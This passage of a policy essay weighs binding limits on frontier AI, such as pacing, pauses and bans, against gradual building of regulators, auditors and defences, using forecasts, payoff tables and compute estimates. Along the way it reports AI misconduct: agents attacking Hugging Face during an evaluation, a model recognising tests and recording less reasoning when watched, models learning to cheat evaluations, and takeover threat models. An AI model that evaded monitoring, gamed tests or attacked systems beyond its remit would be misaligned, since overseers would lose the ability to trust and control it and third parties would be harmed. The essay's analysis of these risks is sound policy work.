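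Under Ord's forecast, an agreement as quick as the Montreal Protocol would have about a 90% chance of being ready in time, and one as slow as the Chemical Weapons Convention about a 40% chance. In the earlier example, developing verification alongside the negotiations cuts the process from seven years to four. This raises the chance of being ready in time from 65% to 80% under Ord's forecast, and from 8% to 20% under the near-2027 forecast.

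The calculation treats lead time as fixed and independent of AI progress, but a frightening incident could shorten it. Congress might then pass in weeks a law it would otherwise have debated for years. The same incident might be a sign that the milestone was closer than forecasters had thought, which would offset some of the time saved. Lead times could also lengthen, for example if a company sued to block an order or a new administration dropped it.

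For some dangers, T is already zero. OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattack, so any new measure would come after that capability has arrived. A rule could still take effect before the capability spreads to open-weight models, which would happen between January and July 2027 if the lags given earlier hold. An order that takes six months, begun in December 2026, would take effect in June 2027, near the end of that range. A law that takes two years would come too late.

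## The case for binding limits now

If a government starts work on an ordinary law in December 2026, the capability it wants to control may arrive before the law takes effect. Advocates of binding limits conclude that governments should restrict the most advanced AI development now and refine the rules later. Their argument has five premises, some of which depend on AI timelines much more than others.

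| Premise | Does it depend on timelines? |
|---|---|
| A dangerous milestone may arrive within a few years | Entirely |
| The harm could be irreversible | No |
| Safety methods will not be ready | Partly: longer timelines give researchers more time |
| Slower measures would arrive too late | Entirely |
| A binding limit can work | Mostly not, though haste makes compliance harder to check |

None of these premises has to be certain. The equally weighted mixture of forecasts gave something like AGI a 34% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If, for illustration, it would lead to disaster in half of those futures and a limit would prevent half of those disasters, the limit would avert a disaster in about 8.5% of all futures. An 8.5% chance might not justify a drastic rule against a loss that society could repair, but it matters much more if the loss is permanent.

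### What could go wrong while governments wait

The gravest harm that advocates describe is an AI takeover, which Christiano defines as AI systems pursuing their own goals when people can no longer stop them. Even Donald Trump would then be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at about even if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real chance is much lower, and he admits that no quantitative model or comparable history supports any particular number. A takeover would be just as permanent in 2058 as in 2028, so this premise doesn't depend on the date.

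Other harms would be severe but recoverable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) imagines more capable agents behaving as badly as those in the Hugging Face hack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of them could take over the internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Countries have recovered from losses of that size, so the risk of such a botnet is a good reason for temporary limits but a weaker one for a permanent ban.

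Current models provide evidence that safety methods are not ready. Christiano argues that today's training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's Astra model recognised tests about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

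These findings are about the methods used in 2026. If dangerous capabilities are 20 years away, ordinary research may fix the problems, but if they are two years away, there is much less room for failure. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely and promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong.

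Extra time helps only if researchers can use it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. Current models do show it, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On this reasoning, a slowdown is most useful shortly before dangerous capabilities arrive, and a government that waits until it is sure when that will be will miss the best time for one.

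Legislatures may still act too late. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. How much this slowness matters depends on the forecast. A law that takes two years from the end of 2026 has a 37% chance of being ready in time under the near-2027 forecast, but a 90% chance under Ord's.

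### Why voluntary restraint may not last

Each AI company could slow down without a law, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that none can risk doing so alone, even though many AI leaders think a slowdown may soon be necessary. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. The table gives one company's payoff in an invented example.

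| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

A company always scores one point more by racing, so both companies race and get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would each get if both slowed down. A penalty of 2 points for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the other company does. But if inspectors catch fewer than half of violations, the average penalty falls below 1 point and racing is the better choice again. A binding limit therefore needs inspections as well as a law.

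Companies do sometimes hold back on their own despite competition. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. But such restraint may not last as the stakes rise. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

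ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discusses another alternative, product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. This could discourage carelessness without limiting development. But a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and no court could compensate anyone after an AI takeover. Amodei wants to keep liability alongside regulation but rejects the idea that liability alone would be enough.

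### Pacing, pausing and banning

Advocates disagree about how strict a limit should be. *Pacing* lets training continue but slows the growth of AI capabilities or makes each advance conditional on safety work. A *pause* stops a specified activity for a set period or until developers meet a condition. A *ban* prohibits a kind of AI system until lawmakers lift it.

The campaign for pacing AI development began inside the companies. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown yet, so people who thought one was premature could still sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In an early count,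 about 4% of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's founders.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligence, thought the letter was too mild. He said experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. He argued that a bridge would be closed immediately if engineers disagreed in that way about whether it would collapse.

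Other proposals would slow or stop development. In September, Amodei called for evaluators inside every leading company and for coordination among democracies, then with China. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) added the outline of a law. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario known as Plan A, recommends a US–China deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, drafts a treaty to halt the most dangerous work.

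| Proposal | Who must comply | Limit | Checks | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's law (pacing) | Leading AI companies, but not smaller ones | A waiting period before a much more capable model helps build its successor; no training or release above set capability levels without matching safety | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside each company | The waiting period runs out, or safety catches up |
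| Christiano's slowdown (pacing) | Leading developers | A slower pace, starting now | Transparency and shared safety standards, followed by international coordination | Developers and governments have the security and risk management to brake later |
| Plan A (a pause, then pacing) | The United States, China and their developers | No rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI research | Developers publish the research done in their training data centres | Superintelligence arrives around 2040 |
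| MIRI's agreement (an open-ended pause) | Countries that join, led by the United States and China | No large training runs or research towards superintelligence | Inspectors track AI chips and how owners use them | Development can continue without catastrophic risk |

Amodei's waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it would initially last 60 to 90 days, an expert agency could extend it, and safety work would be exempt. Even in a runaway loop, a company that had to wait 90 days between finishing a model and using it to build the next could complete at most about four such steps a year, or about six with a 60-day wait.

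The waiting period would not limit the size of each step, so Amodei would add capability thresholds. If a model crossed one without a matching improvement in safety, regulators could block its training or release. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but proposes no specific thresholds. In *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier of AI capability, which would make any threshold hard to set. thezvi worries that an uncooperative company could easily satisfy the required risk assessments on paper.

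Christiano's proposal is less exact about the limit, but he wants developers to use the slower period to prepare for a time when they must stop quickly. A country that waits for an emergency before slowing down would have to invent its inspections and security while the emergency was under way.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has called for a prohibition that could later be lifted, and its call has more than 50,000 signatories, according to AI Safety Newsletter. Amodei opposes even a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose great benefits.

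### Would China overtake the United States?

Trump puts the objection about rivals most bluntly. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he called fear of AI a "hoax" within days of Amodei's September essay and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that developers buy to go faster, also opposed the slowdown.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies might not keep their pace if American companies slowed down. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, partly because Chinese developers learn from American models. One method is *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk estimates that without such help China would be 13 or 14 months behind. It concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would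 shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

The figures behind this conclusion allow a rough check. The Institute for Progress estimates that leading American companies have 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a 13-month lead, and that Chinese companies recover about half of that lead through distillation. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling adds about three months. If American companies gave up half their computing power, their remaining lead would fall from about six and a half months to about three, and it would disappear if they gave up three-quarters.

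This calculation assumes that Chinese companies would gain as much from copying as before, which is pessimistic because they would have fewer new American models to copy. But it also assumes that China's supply of chips would not improve. A moderate American slowdown therefore looks feasible for a while, but a long or severe one would need China's cooperation or effective controls on its access to chips.

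The United States could protect more of its lead by delaying only the release of new models. If companies held each model back for six more months, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months to learn from it. But companies would still build and use those models internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the delay would do little to prevent accidents before release.

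A deal with China would allow a stricter limit, but critics doubt that anyone could enforce it. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that only the United States would comply, because inspectors could not verify what Chinese companies were doing. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty, which left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. Training runs are similarly hard to tell apart from ordinary use.

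This is a serious objection to a treaty that relies on trust, and supporters of both Plan A and MIRI's agreement accept that verification is essential. The objection is weaker against a limited first agreement. Amodei suggests four levels of coordination with China, from a joint ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, so the United States and China could begin with promises that need less inspection.

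China would also have to want an agreement. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei does want to keep advanced chips from China while asking it to cooperate. The New Indian Express applies a mathematical model of a two-country race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the case closest to Amodei's plan, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. The sprint ends when the country behind comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. If the model is right, chip controls can protect a lead during a slowdown, but evidence about AI accidents would do more to bring China into an agreement.

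### Chips that accumulate during a pause

Chipmakers might keep making chips during a pause in training. When the pause ended, developers could use all the new chips at once, and AI might advance in a sudden jump that is harder to control than steady progress.

How far developers could jump ahead when a pause ends depends on what the pause covers. Suppose effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, and that during a two-year pause in training, the supply of chips doubles and algorithms improve threefold each year. The table shows how large the jump could be.

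| What stops for two years | Jump in effective compute at the end | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 36-fold | 5 months |
| Training runs and research on algorithms | 4-fold | 17 months |
| Training runs, research and growth in chips | None | 24 months |

Most of the delay from a pause on training alone would therefore disappear soon after the pause ended. Researchers would still have had two years to study existing models, which was Amodei's main reason for wanting the delay. But society would then face more than a year and a half of normal progress at once. Companies might buy fewer chips if they could not train with them, which would make the jump smaller, but they would still need chips to serve customers.

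Pacing mostly avoids the problem because developers keep advancing in smaller steps. A government could also end a pause gradually, by raising the permitted size of training runs every few months. Under Plan A, the computing power built since the deal began would be destroyed if the deal broke down, possibly by kill switches under the rival country's control. This would remove the advantage of stockpiling chips and then leaving the deal. The switches would require each country to trust that its rival would not use them for any other purpose.

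### Who would control the limits?

Whoever enforces a limit decides which companies may continue. Dossier suggests that the signatories of the staff letter would probably sit on an international committee with that power. A government that enforced the limit would also learn what every company's best models can do. It could favour one company, or reserve a dangerous capability for its own use.

Critics have similar worries about the companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would protect Anthropic from new competitors, and reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, one of its outside evaluators, $1 billion over five years. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that the commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it. He sees this as a reason to doubt that the industry should regulate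 itself, so his criticism supports public rules more than no rules.

Amodei answers part of the objection by exempting smaller companies and saying that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. Plan A would go further by letting several companies in different countries reach similar capabilities, so that no project gained an overwhelming lead. Racing can also concentrate power, since the first company or country with superintelligence might dominate the others. None of these answers removes the danger that a government will abuse its authority, so any emergency power to stop AI development would need an expiry date and court review.

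### Benefits that arrive later

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so by his own estimate even a short delay could lead to many deaths. Dossier asks whether officials would tell someone with advanced cancer that their treatment had to wait for an international committee.

Rodriguez replies that people could keep using current models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini under a limit on new ones, and she thinks existing models alone could transform science and medicine. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Semafor that the group were "not exactly de-growthers", but that people would have to avoid the risks to enjoy the benefits.

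Both replies are reasonable, but they don't eliminate the harm of delay. If only a more capable model could find a certain treatment, patients would have to wait for it. The harm depends heavily on how long the delay lasts. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, while the Plan A scenario delays superintelligence by ten years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues, lists large drawbacks of its own proposal, including the loss of the US lead in AI, possible leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and losses for industry and financial markets. Scher and colleagues still prefer the agreement because they think a race to superintelligence would be even more dangerous.

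### If the feared capability doesn't arrive

A government might impose strict limits and then see no sign of the danger it had warned about. A reader of Astral Codex Ten wished that Plan A had given more space to a future in which recursive self-improvement stalls or slows down. People might then conclude that the limits had achieved nothing and ignore the next warning, even if it was correct.

Governments that justified a limit by saying that AGI would arrive by the end of 2027 would probably appear to be wrong, because the mixture of forecasts put the chance of something like AGI by then at roughly 10–30%. They would also appear to be wrong if the limit succeeded, because the public cannot easily distinguish a disaster that the government prevented from one that was never going to happen.

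Advocates can reduce the damage by describing a limit as insurance against a possible danger, and by explaining in advance what evidence would lead them to relax it. Past experience is mildly encouraging. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Developers didn't pause and no catastrophe followed, yet more than a thousand AI company employees still supported preparations for a slowdown three years later. But that pause was never imposed, and the public might be much less forgiving of a mistaken limit that had deprived them of jobs or medical treatment.

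### Is it already too late for laws?

Very short timelines can also be a reason not to seek new laws. Some people who expected AGI before 2030 reached this conclusion around the time ChatGPT appeared. Advocates would have to change public opinion, then persuade legislators, then wait for agencies to write the rules. If that takes longer than developing AGI, advocates might achieve more by persuading the few companies that could build it.

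Short timelines expose a weakness in the case for binding limits, because they make a law more urgent but less likely to be ready in time. But persuading companies to restrain themselves leaves them under the same competitive pressure that made voluntary restraint unreliable. Amodei recommends doing both. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should agree on standards "in parallel with the regulatory route" because laws take time.

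Governments can also impose binding limits quickly, without waiting for legislatures to pass AI laws. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Washington acted twice within five weeks in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to leading models. Fortune (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, after officials found that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models.

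A crisis can also shorten the political process. Before the Hugging Face hack, the blogger thezvi considered a forced slowdown premature. Afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix severe problems in its models. Legislators may change their minds just as quickly after a more damaging attack, but the first serious incident could be irreversible.

Binding limits therefore need not always come too late, because executive action and crises can speed up some kinds. The restrictions of summer 2026 affected who could use finished models, but no federal law expressly authorises an order to stop training, and a political crisis does not create inspectors or ways to monitor chips. The shorter the timeline, the stronger the case for using existing powers first and for asking Congress only for a narrow emergency power over training.

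## The case for building institutions gradually

Supporters of a gradual approach mostly agree that AI could cause serious harm, but they doubt that governments know enough to write strict rules well or have the staff to enforce them. They would rather spend the next few years training regulators, developing standards and protecting the systems that attackers might target.

Supporters of building institutions gradually argue that AI changes the world only as people adopt it, which takes years or decades. They also argue that rules written early tend to regulate the wrong thing. In their view, strict rules fail without competent regulators, standards and auditors, and last only if the public and other countries accept them. Stronger defences, they argue, by contrast reduce harm no matter when dangerous AI arrives.

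### Why effects may lag behind capabilities

The best-known account of slow adoption is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can and should keep under control, and they expect it to spread through society much as earlier technologies did. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor. Narayanan told Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that existential threats are a valid worry, but he sees many bottlenecks between a more capable model and effects on that scale.

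The essay separates three processes that people often combine under "AI progress":

- *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models, that make AI more capable.
- *Innovation* turns those methods into products and applications.
- *Adoption* happens when people and organisations start to use the applications. *Diffusion* is the gradual spread of that use through the economy.

Invention can be very fast, but innovation slows down where mistakes have serious consequences. Within hours, the program AlphaZero learned to beat people at chess by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also learned from their own driving, but they took more than two decades to improve because developers could not safely put early versions on many roads at once.

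Adoption is slower still, because organisations have to change how they work. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners had rebuilt factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Generative AI seems to have spread faster than personal computers did. About 40% of US adults adopted it within two years of the first mass-market product, while computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that the comparison ignores how many hours people use each technology.

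Narayanan updated the framework in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter he writes with Kapoor. He now separates early adoption from a much slower stage of adaptation, in which whole industries reorganise. He thinks adaptation takes decades and has not really started even in software engineering. He also says the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, which many advocates of binding limits expect to happen.

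*My AI Opinions* accepts that adoption is slow, but its forecasts imply that institutions would probably still be learning from one generation of AI when a far more powerful one appeared. The post gives an even chance that less than four years will separate AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from AI that is smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. Its median estimate for the diffusion gap is ten years, so superhuman AI would probably arrive before society had finished adopting human-level AI.

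*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR's findings at Anthropic do not settle this disagreement. METR studied the automation of AI research, but not the later step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at nearly everything. People with long timelines usually argue that this later step depends on things outside the laboratory, such as collecting data in other fields.

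Slow adoption is a good reason to expect jobs and economic output to change gradually. It protects much less against misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). An attacker can cause harm without first reorganising a company, so Narayanan and Kapoor rely on better defences to address misuse.

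### Resilience and the time to prepare

*Resilience* is a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast it with *nonproliferation*, which means restricting who can build, release or use powerful models in order to keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers.

Some advocates of gradual institution-building argue that nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. But the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and rivals can match leading models within months. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat restrictions on who can build AI, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

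They also expect enforcement to become steadily more intrusive. A government that began by restricting chips might go on to restrict open-weight models, access to commercial models, published research and even the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of nonproliferation where the restrictions would stop.

Advocates of building institutions gradually cite encryption as a precedent. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

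Narayanan and Kapoor are open to some restrictions. They want stronger justification for a measure that acts on harm not yet demonstrated, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. They consider chip export controls a modest intervention, and they think voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time.

Recommended cybersecurity measures include paying people to report flaws and using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. For biology, the recommendations include screening orders for synthetic genetic material and tracking dangerous supplies. These measures work whether or not an attacker uses AI.

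Their main evidence comes from automated tools such as *fuzzers*, which look for flaws in a program by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. These tools have long found flaws on a scale that people cannot match, and anyone could download them. Yet defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had better access to their own systems. The comparison is less reassuring for the models of late 2026, because someone must still turn the flaw a fuzzer finds into an attack, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra carried out a whole attack on a simulated network by itself.

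Helen Toner combines resilience with some delay. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes two policy targets. A *frontier target* is whichever AI systems are most advanced at the time, which governments can find because such systems need huge data centres. A *fixed-capability target* is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, and it becomes cheaper to reproduce every year. She compares this to a world where bombs need less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large enough plot of land.

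Toner proposes using the adaptation buffer, the time before a new capability spreads, to prepare for attacks. Governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure, support new defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and plan for recovery. They could lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release of the capability, or by forecasting it earlier so that preparation starts sooner.

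Suppose a defence programme can secure 5% of a country's vulnerable organisations each month. If open-weight models trail the leaders by four to seven months, the programme could secure 20–35% of the organisations before a dangerous capability spreads. A six-month delay in release and a forecast that let work start six months earlier would together raise that to 80–95%. Real programmes may be much slower at first, because they have to hire people and find the weak systems.

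Toner sets two limits on her proposal. She doubts that society would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years. She also does not apply the argument to AI takeover, because people have long experience of adapting to misused tools but none of controlling machines more capable than themselves.

A government can fund defensive work while also restricting AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends defensive work as a complement to restrictions, which become less feasible as more developers can build the technology. Such work aims to reduce the harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. Resilience is therefore a strong reason to fund defence whether governance is fast or slow, but a weaker reason to oppose limits on frontier AI.

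### Rules that regulate the wrong thing

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, society can easily change how it develops but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

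Legislators have already faced both sides of the dilemma with AI. The European Commission left general-purpose models out of its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Five years later, legislators know much more about these models, but the companies that build them are far more powerful. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

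Collingridge recommended decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply when they turn out to be wrong. Gradualists can cite this advice against rigid early rules. But it also counts against simply waiting, because mistakes become harder to correct as society comes to depend on the technology.

The AI Act's computing threshold shows how quickly a rule can go out of date. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" and therefore needs extra safeguards. Negotiators agreed on the law in December 2023, when GPT-4 was among the few models above that threshold. The table assumes that algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since 2022.

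| Quantity | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, trained in 2022 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Threshold in the AI Act | 10²⁵ |
| A model as capable as GPT-4, trained with the algorithms of 2026 | About 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Largest model that the sites planned for 2026 could train | About 4 × 10²⁷ |

By 2026 a developer could therefore match GPT-4 with about a fortieth of the computation that triggers the extra duties, while the largest possible training run was 400 times the threshold. The threshold would have had to fall about 80-fold in four years to keep covering models as capable as those it first covered, but rise about 200-fold, in line with the growth of training computation, to keep covering only the leading models. A single threshold cannot do both. It also does not account for the extra ability that reasoning models gain by working longer on each answer.

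Computation still has practical advantages, because developers can estimate it before training begins and regulators can use it to decide which models to examine first. The Act also lets the Commission change the threshold, or apply the extra duties to a model below it, without a new law. The example is therefore a better argument against thresholds that are hard to change than against acting early.

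Export controls could also go out of date, because a rule that could help if transformative AI arrives in 2028 could hurt if it arrives in 2035. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord suggests that by 2035 US limits on chip sales may have backfired by pushing China to build its own chip industry. He notes that the White House considered this risk when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

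### Regulators, auditors and public consent

A regulator that must approve each new model needs a test that separates safe models from unsafe ones, and staff who can run it. Lawfare warns that an arbitrary approval process, with unknown standards and contested legal authority, is unlikely to make AI reliably safer. A company might win approval because it gets on well with the government. Missing standards have already delayed the EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI.

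Independent auditing is also at an early stage, and the profession needs time to learn from experience. Mother Jones reports that groups such as METR can enter AI companies only as company policy allows. Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compares such arrangements to bank examinations, but bank examiners have legal powers and do not depend on the bank's goodwill. After Anthropic offered a job to one of METR's co-authors, METR changed its rules so that staff in that position must withdraw from the work.

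Public consent is harder to build than technical skill. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that AI laws are brittle if they depend on the president and the executive branch to cooperate. It favours policies that legislators revise repeatedly and several independent bodies oversee, a system that is harder for one leader to abuse or dismantle. International agreements also depend on consent, because each country must trust inspectors' methods before it will accept limits on its own developers.

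The case for building institutions gradually assumes that governments will build them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government is bad at ordinary policymaking after decades of adding procedures and opportunities to block decisions. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a company with a single order. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor could find no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both sides of the debate support.

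Advocates of building institutions gradually argue that the government should learn to make policy properly, because later technologies will also need good policy. This is persuasive if there are decades to prepare, but if dangerous capabilities are two years away, the gradual approach could leave a country with neither strong institutions nor binding limits.

### Harm before anyone adopts the system

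The argument from slow adoption is weakest where an AI system causes harm while it is being used only inside the company developing it. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress in AI methods does not directly determine AI's effects. The Hugging Face hack is a clear counterexample. The agents attacked another company during an evaluation, and nobody outside OpenAI needed to adopt them first.

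MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, cite other such cases, in which government websites in Australia and the United States were attacked. They also mention a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong, though that total gives little indication of how serious each one was. They want policymakers to oversee the development of scientific safety protocols for AI research, because rules that begin at release would come too late.

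Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2026 with the essay *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI took inadequate precautions, and they think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face hack. But they do not consider *AI control*, meaning security measures for AI agents, a solved problem, because keeping control of more capable agents will require new research, better tools and changes inside companies to ensure staff use those tools.

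They also want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, sees less need for new law. He said in an interview described in Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026) that governments could probably adapt and enforce existing laws on cyberattacks. But the main US law against hacking punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack. Clearer liability would help close that gap.

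The 2026 incidents support the claim that ordinary security could have prevented much of the harm so far. They also show that a leading company can fail to use methods it already has. Standards for how companies organise their safety work would therefore need inspections and penalties from the start, which makes this part of the gradual programme urgent. The standards might be in place fairly quickly, because only a few companies run the most capable agents, but they would do little good if one failure inside a laboratory could cause irreversible harm.

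In late September 2026, Narayanan identified a point where his own approach might stop working. He thinks human control can survive a great deal of automation as long as people oversee enough points in the process. Fully autonomous recursive self-improvement could destroy that balance, so he considers it a more important and more practical target for regulation than computing thresholds. Amodei's proposed waiting period targets the same process. So a leading defender of gradual policy and a leading advocate of pacing both see a case for regulating this one activity inside AI companies, though they disagree about how close the danger is.

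### What gradual work achieves by 2027, 2032 and 2045

The value of building institutions depends heavily on how long they have to develop. The table is based on the lead times of earlier laws and treaties and on the assumption that governments keep working at a steady pace.

| Milestone arrives | Probably ready | Probably missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | State laws on safety plans and incident reports, a few outside evaluators and some stronger cyber defences | Licensed auditors, enforceable control standards and ways to monitor chips |
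| 2032 | Experienced auditors, revised standards and perhaps a limited US–China agreement with inspections | Strong defences in many smaller organisations, and any treaty that takes ten years or more |
| 2045 | Mature agencies and professions, with rules that governments have revised several times | Whatever depends on technology that nobody foresaw |

If dangerous capabilities arrive in 2027, gradual work would mostly reduce the damage from misuse and help officials notice trouble sooner. Hashim and colleagues argue that giving up on policy would be a mistake even on short timelines. They report that California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI laboratories in November 2026. California's SB 53 took a year to take effect after it was proposed. At the same speed, the new measures would take effect in November 2027, after several of the dates that Lifland and colleagues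 calculated for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher.

If dangerous capabilities arrive in 2032, institutions would have time to gain practical experience first. If a federal law produced its first audit findings at the end of 2028 and auditors returned every six months, each leading developer would have gone through seven audits by the end of 2031. Regulators could compare companies and drop requirements that had not worked. A four-year effort to negotiate and verify an agreement with China would also have finished, if both governments had stayed committed to it.

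If dangerous AI capabilities arrive in 2045, gradual work on institutions could grow far beyond its original size. Ord recalls that about ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, he did not know what Dafoe meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete to hire them. Another 19 years could produce experienced regulators, auditors and diplomats in many countries. But US institutions would have to survive five more presidential elections, and officials might lose interest in preparing for a danger that had not arrived.

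## Weighing acting too early against acting too late

A government that limits AI development too early gives up benefits for nothing, but if it acts too late, it may suffer harm that no later rule can undo. A short calculation shows how likely the early arrival of dangerous capabilities must be to justify a fast rule.

### The threshold for a fast rule

The calculation uses four quantities:

- p is the chance that the dangerous capability arrives before slower measures are ready.
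- L is the loss if it arrives ungoverned.
- e is the share of that loss that a fast rule would prevent.
- C is the cost of the fast rule, including benefits that people get later or not at all.

On average, the fast rule prevents a loss of p·e·L. It is worth adopting if p·e·L is larger than C, so the threshold is

p* = C / (e·L)

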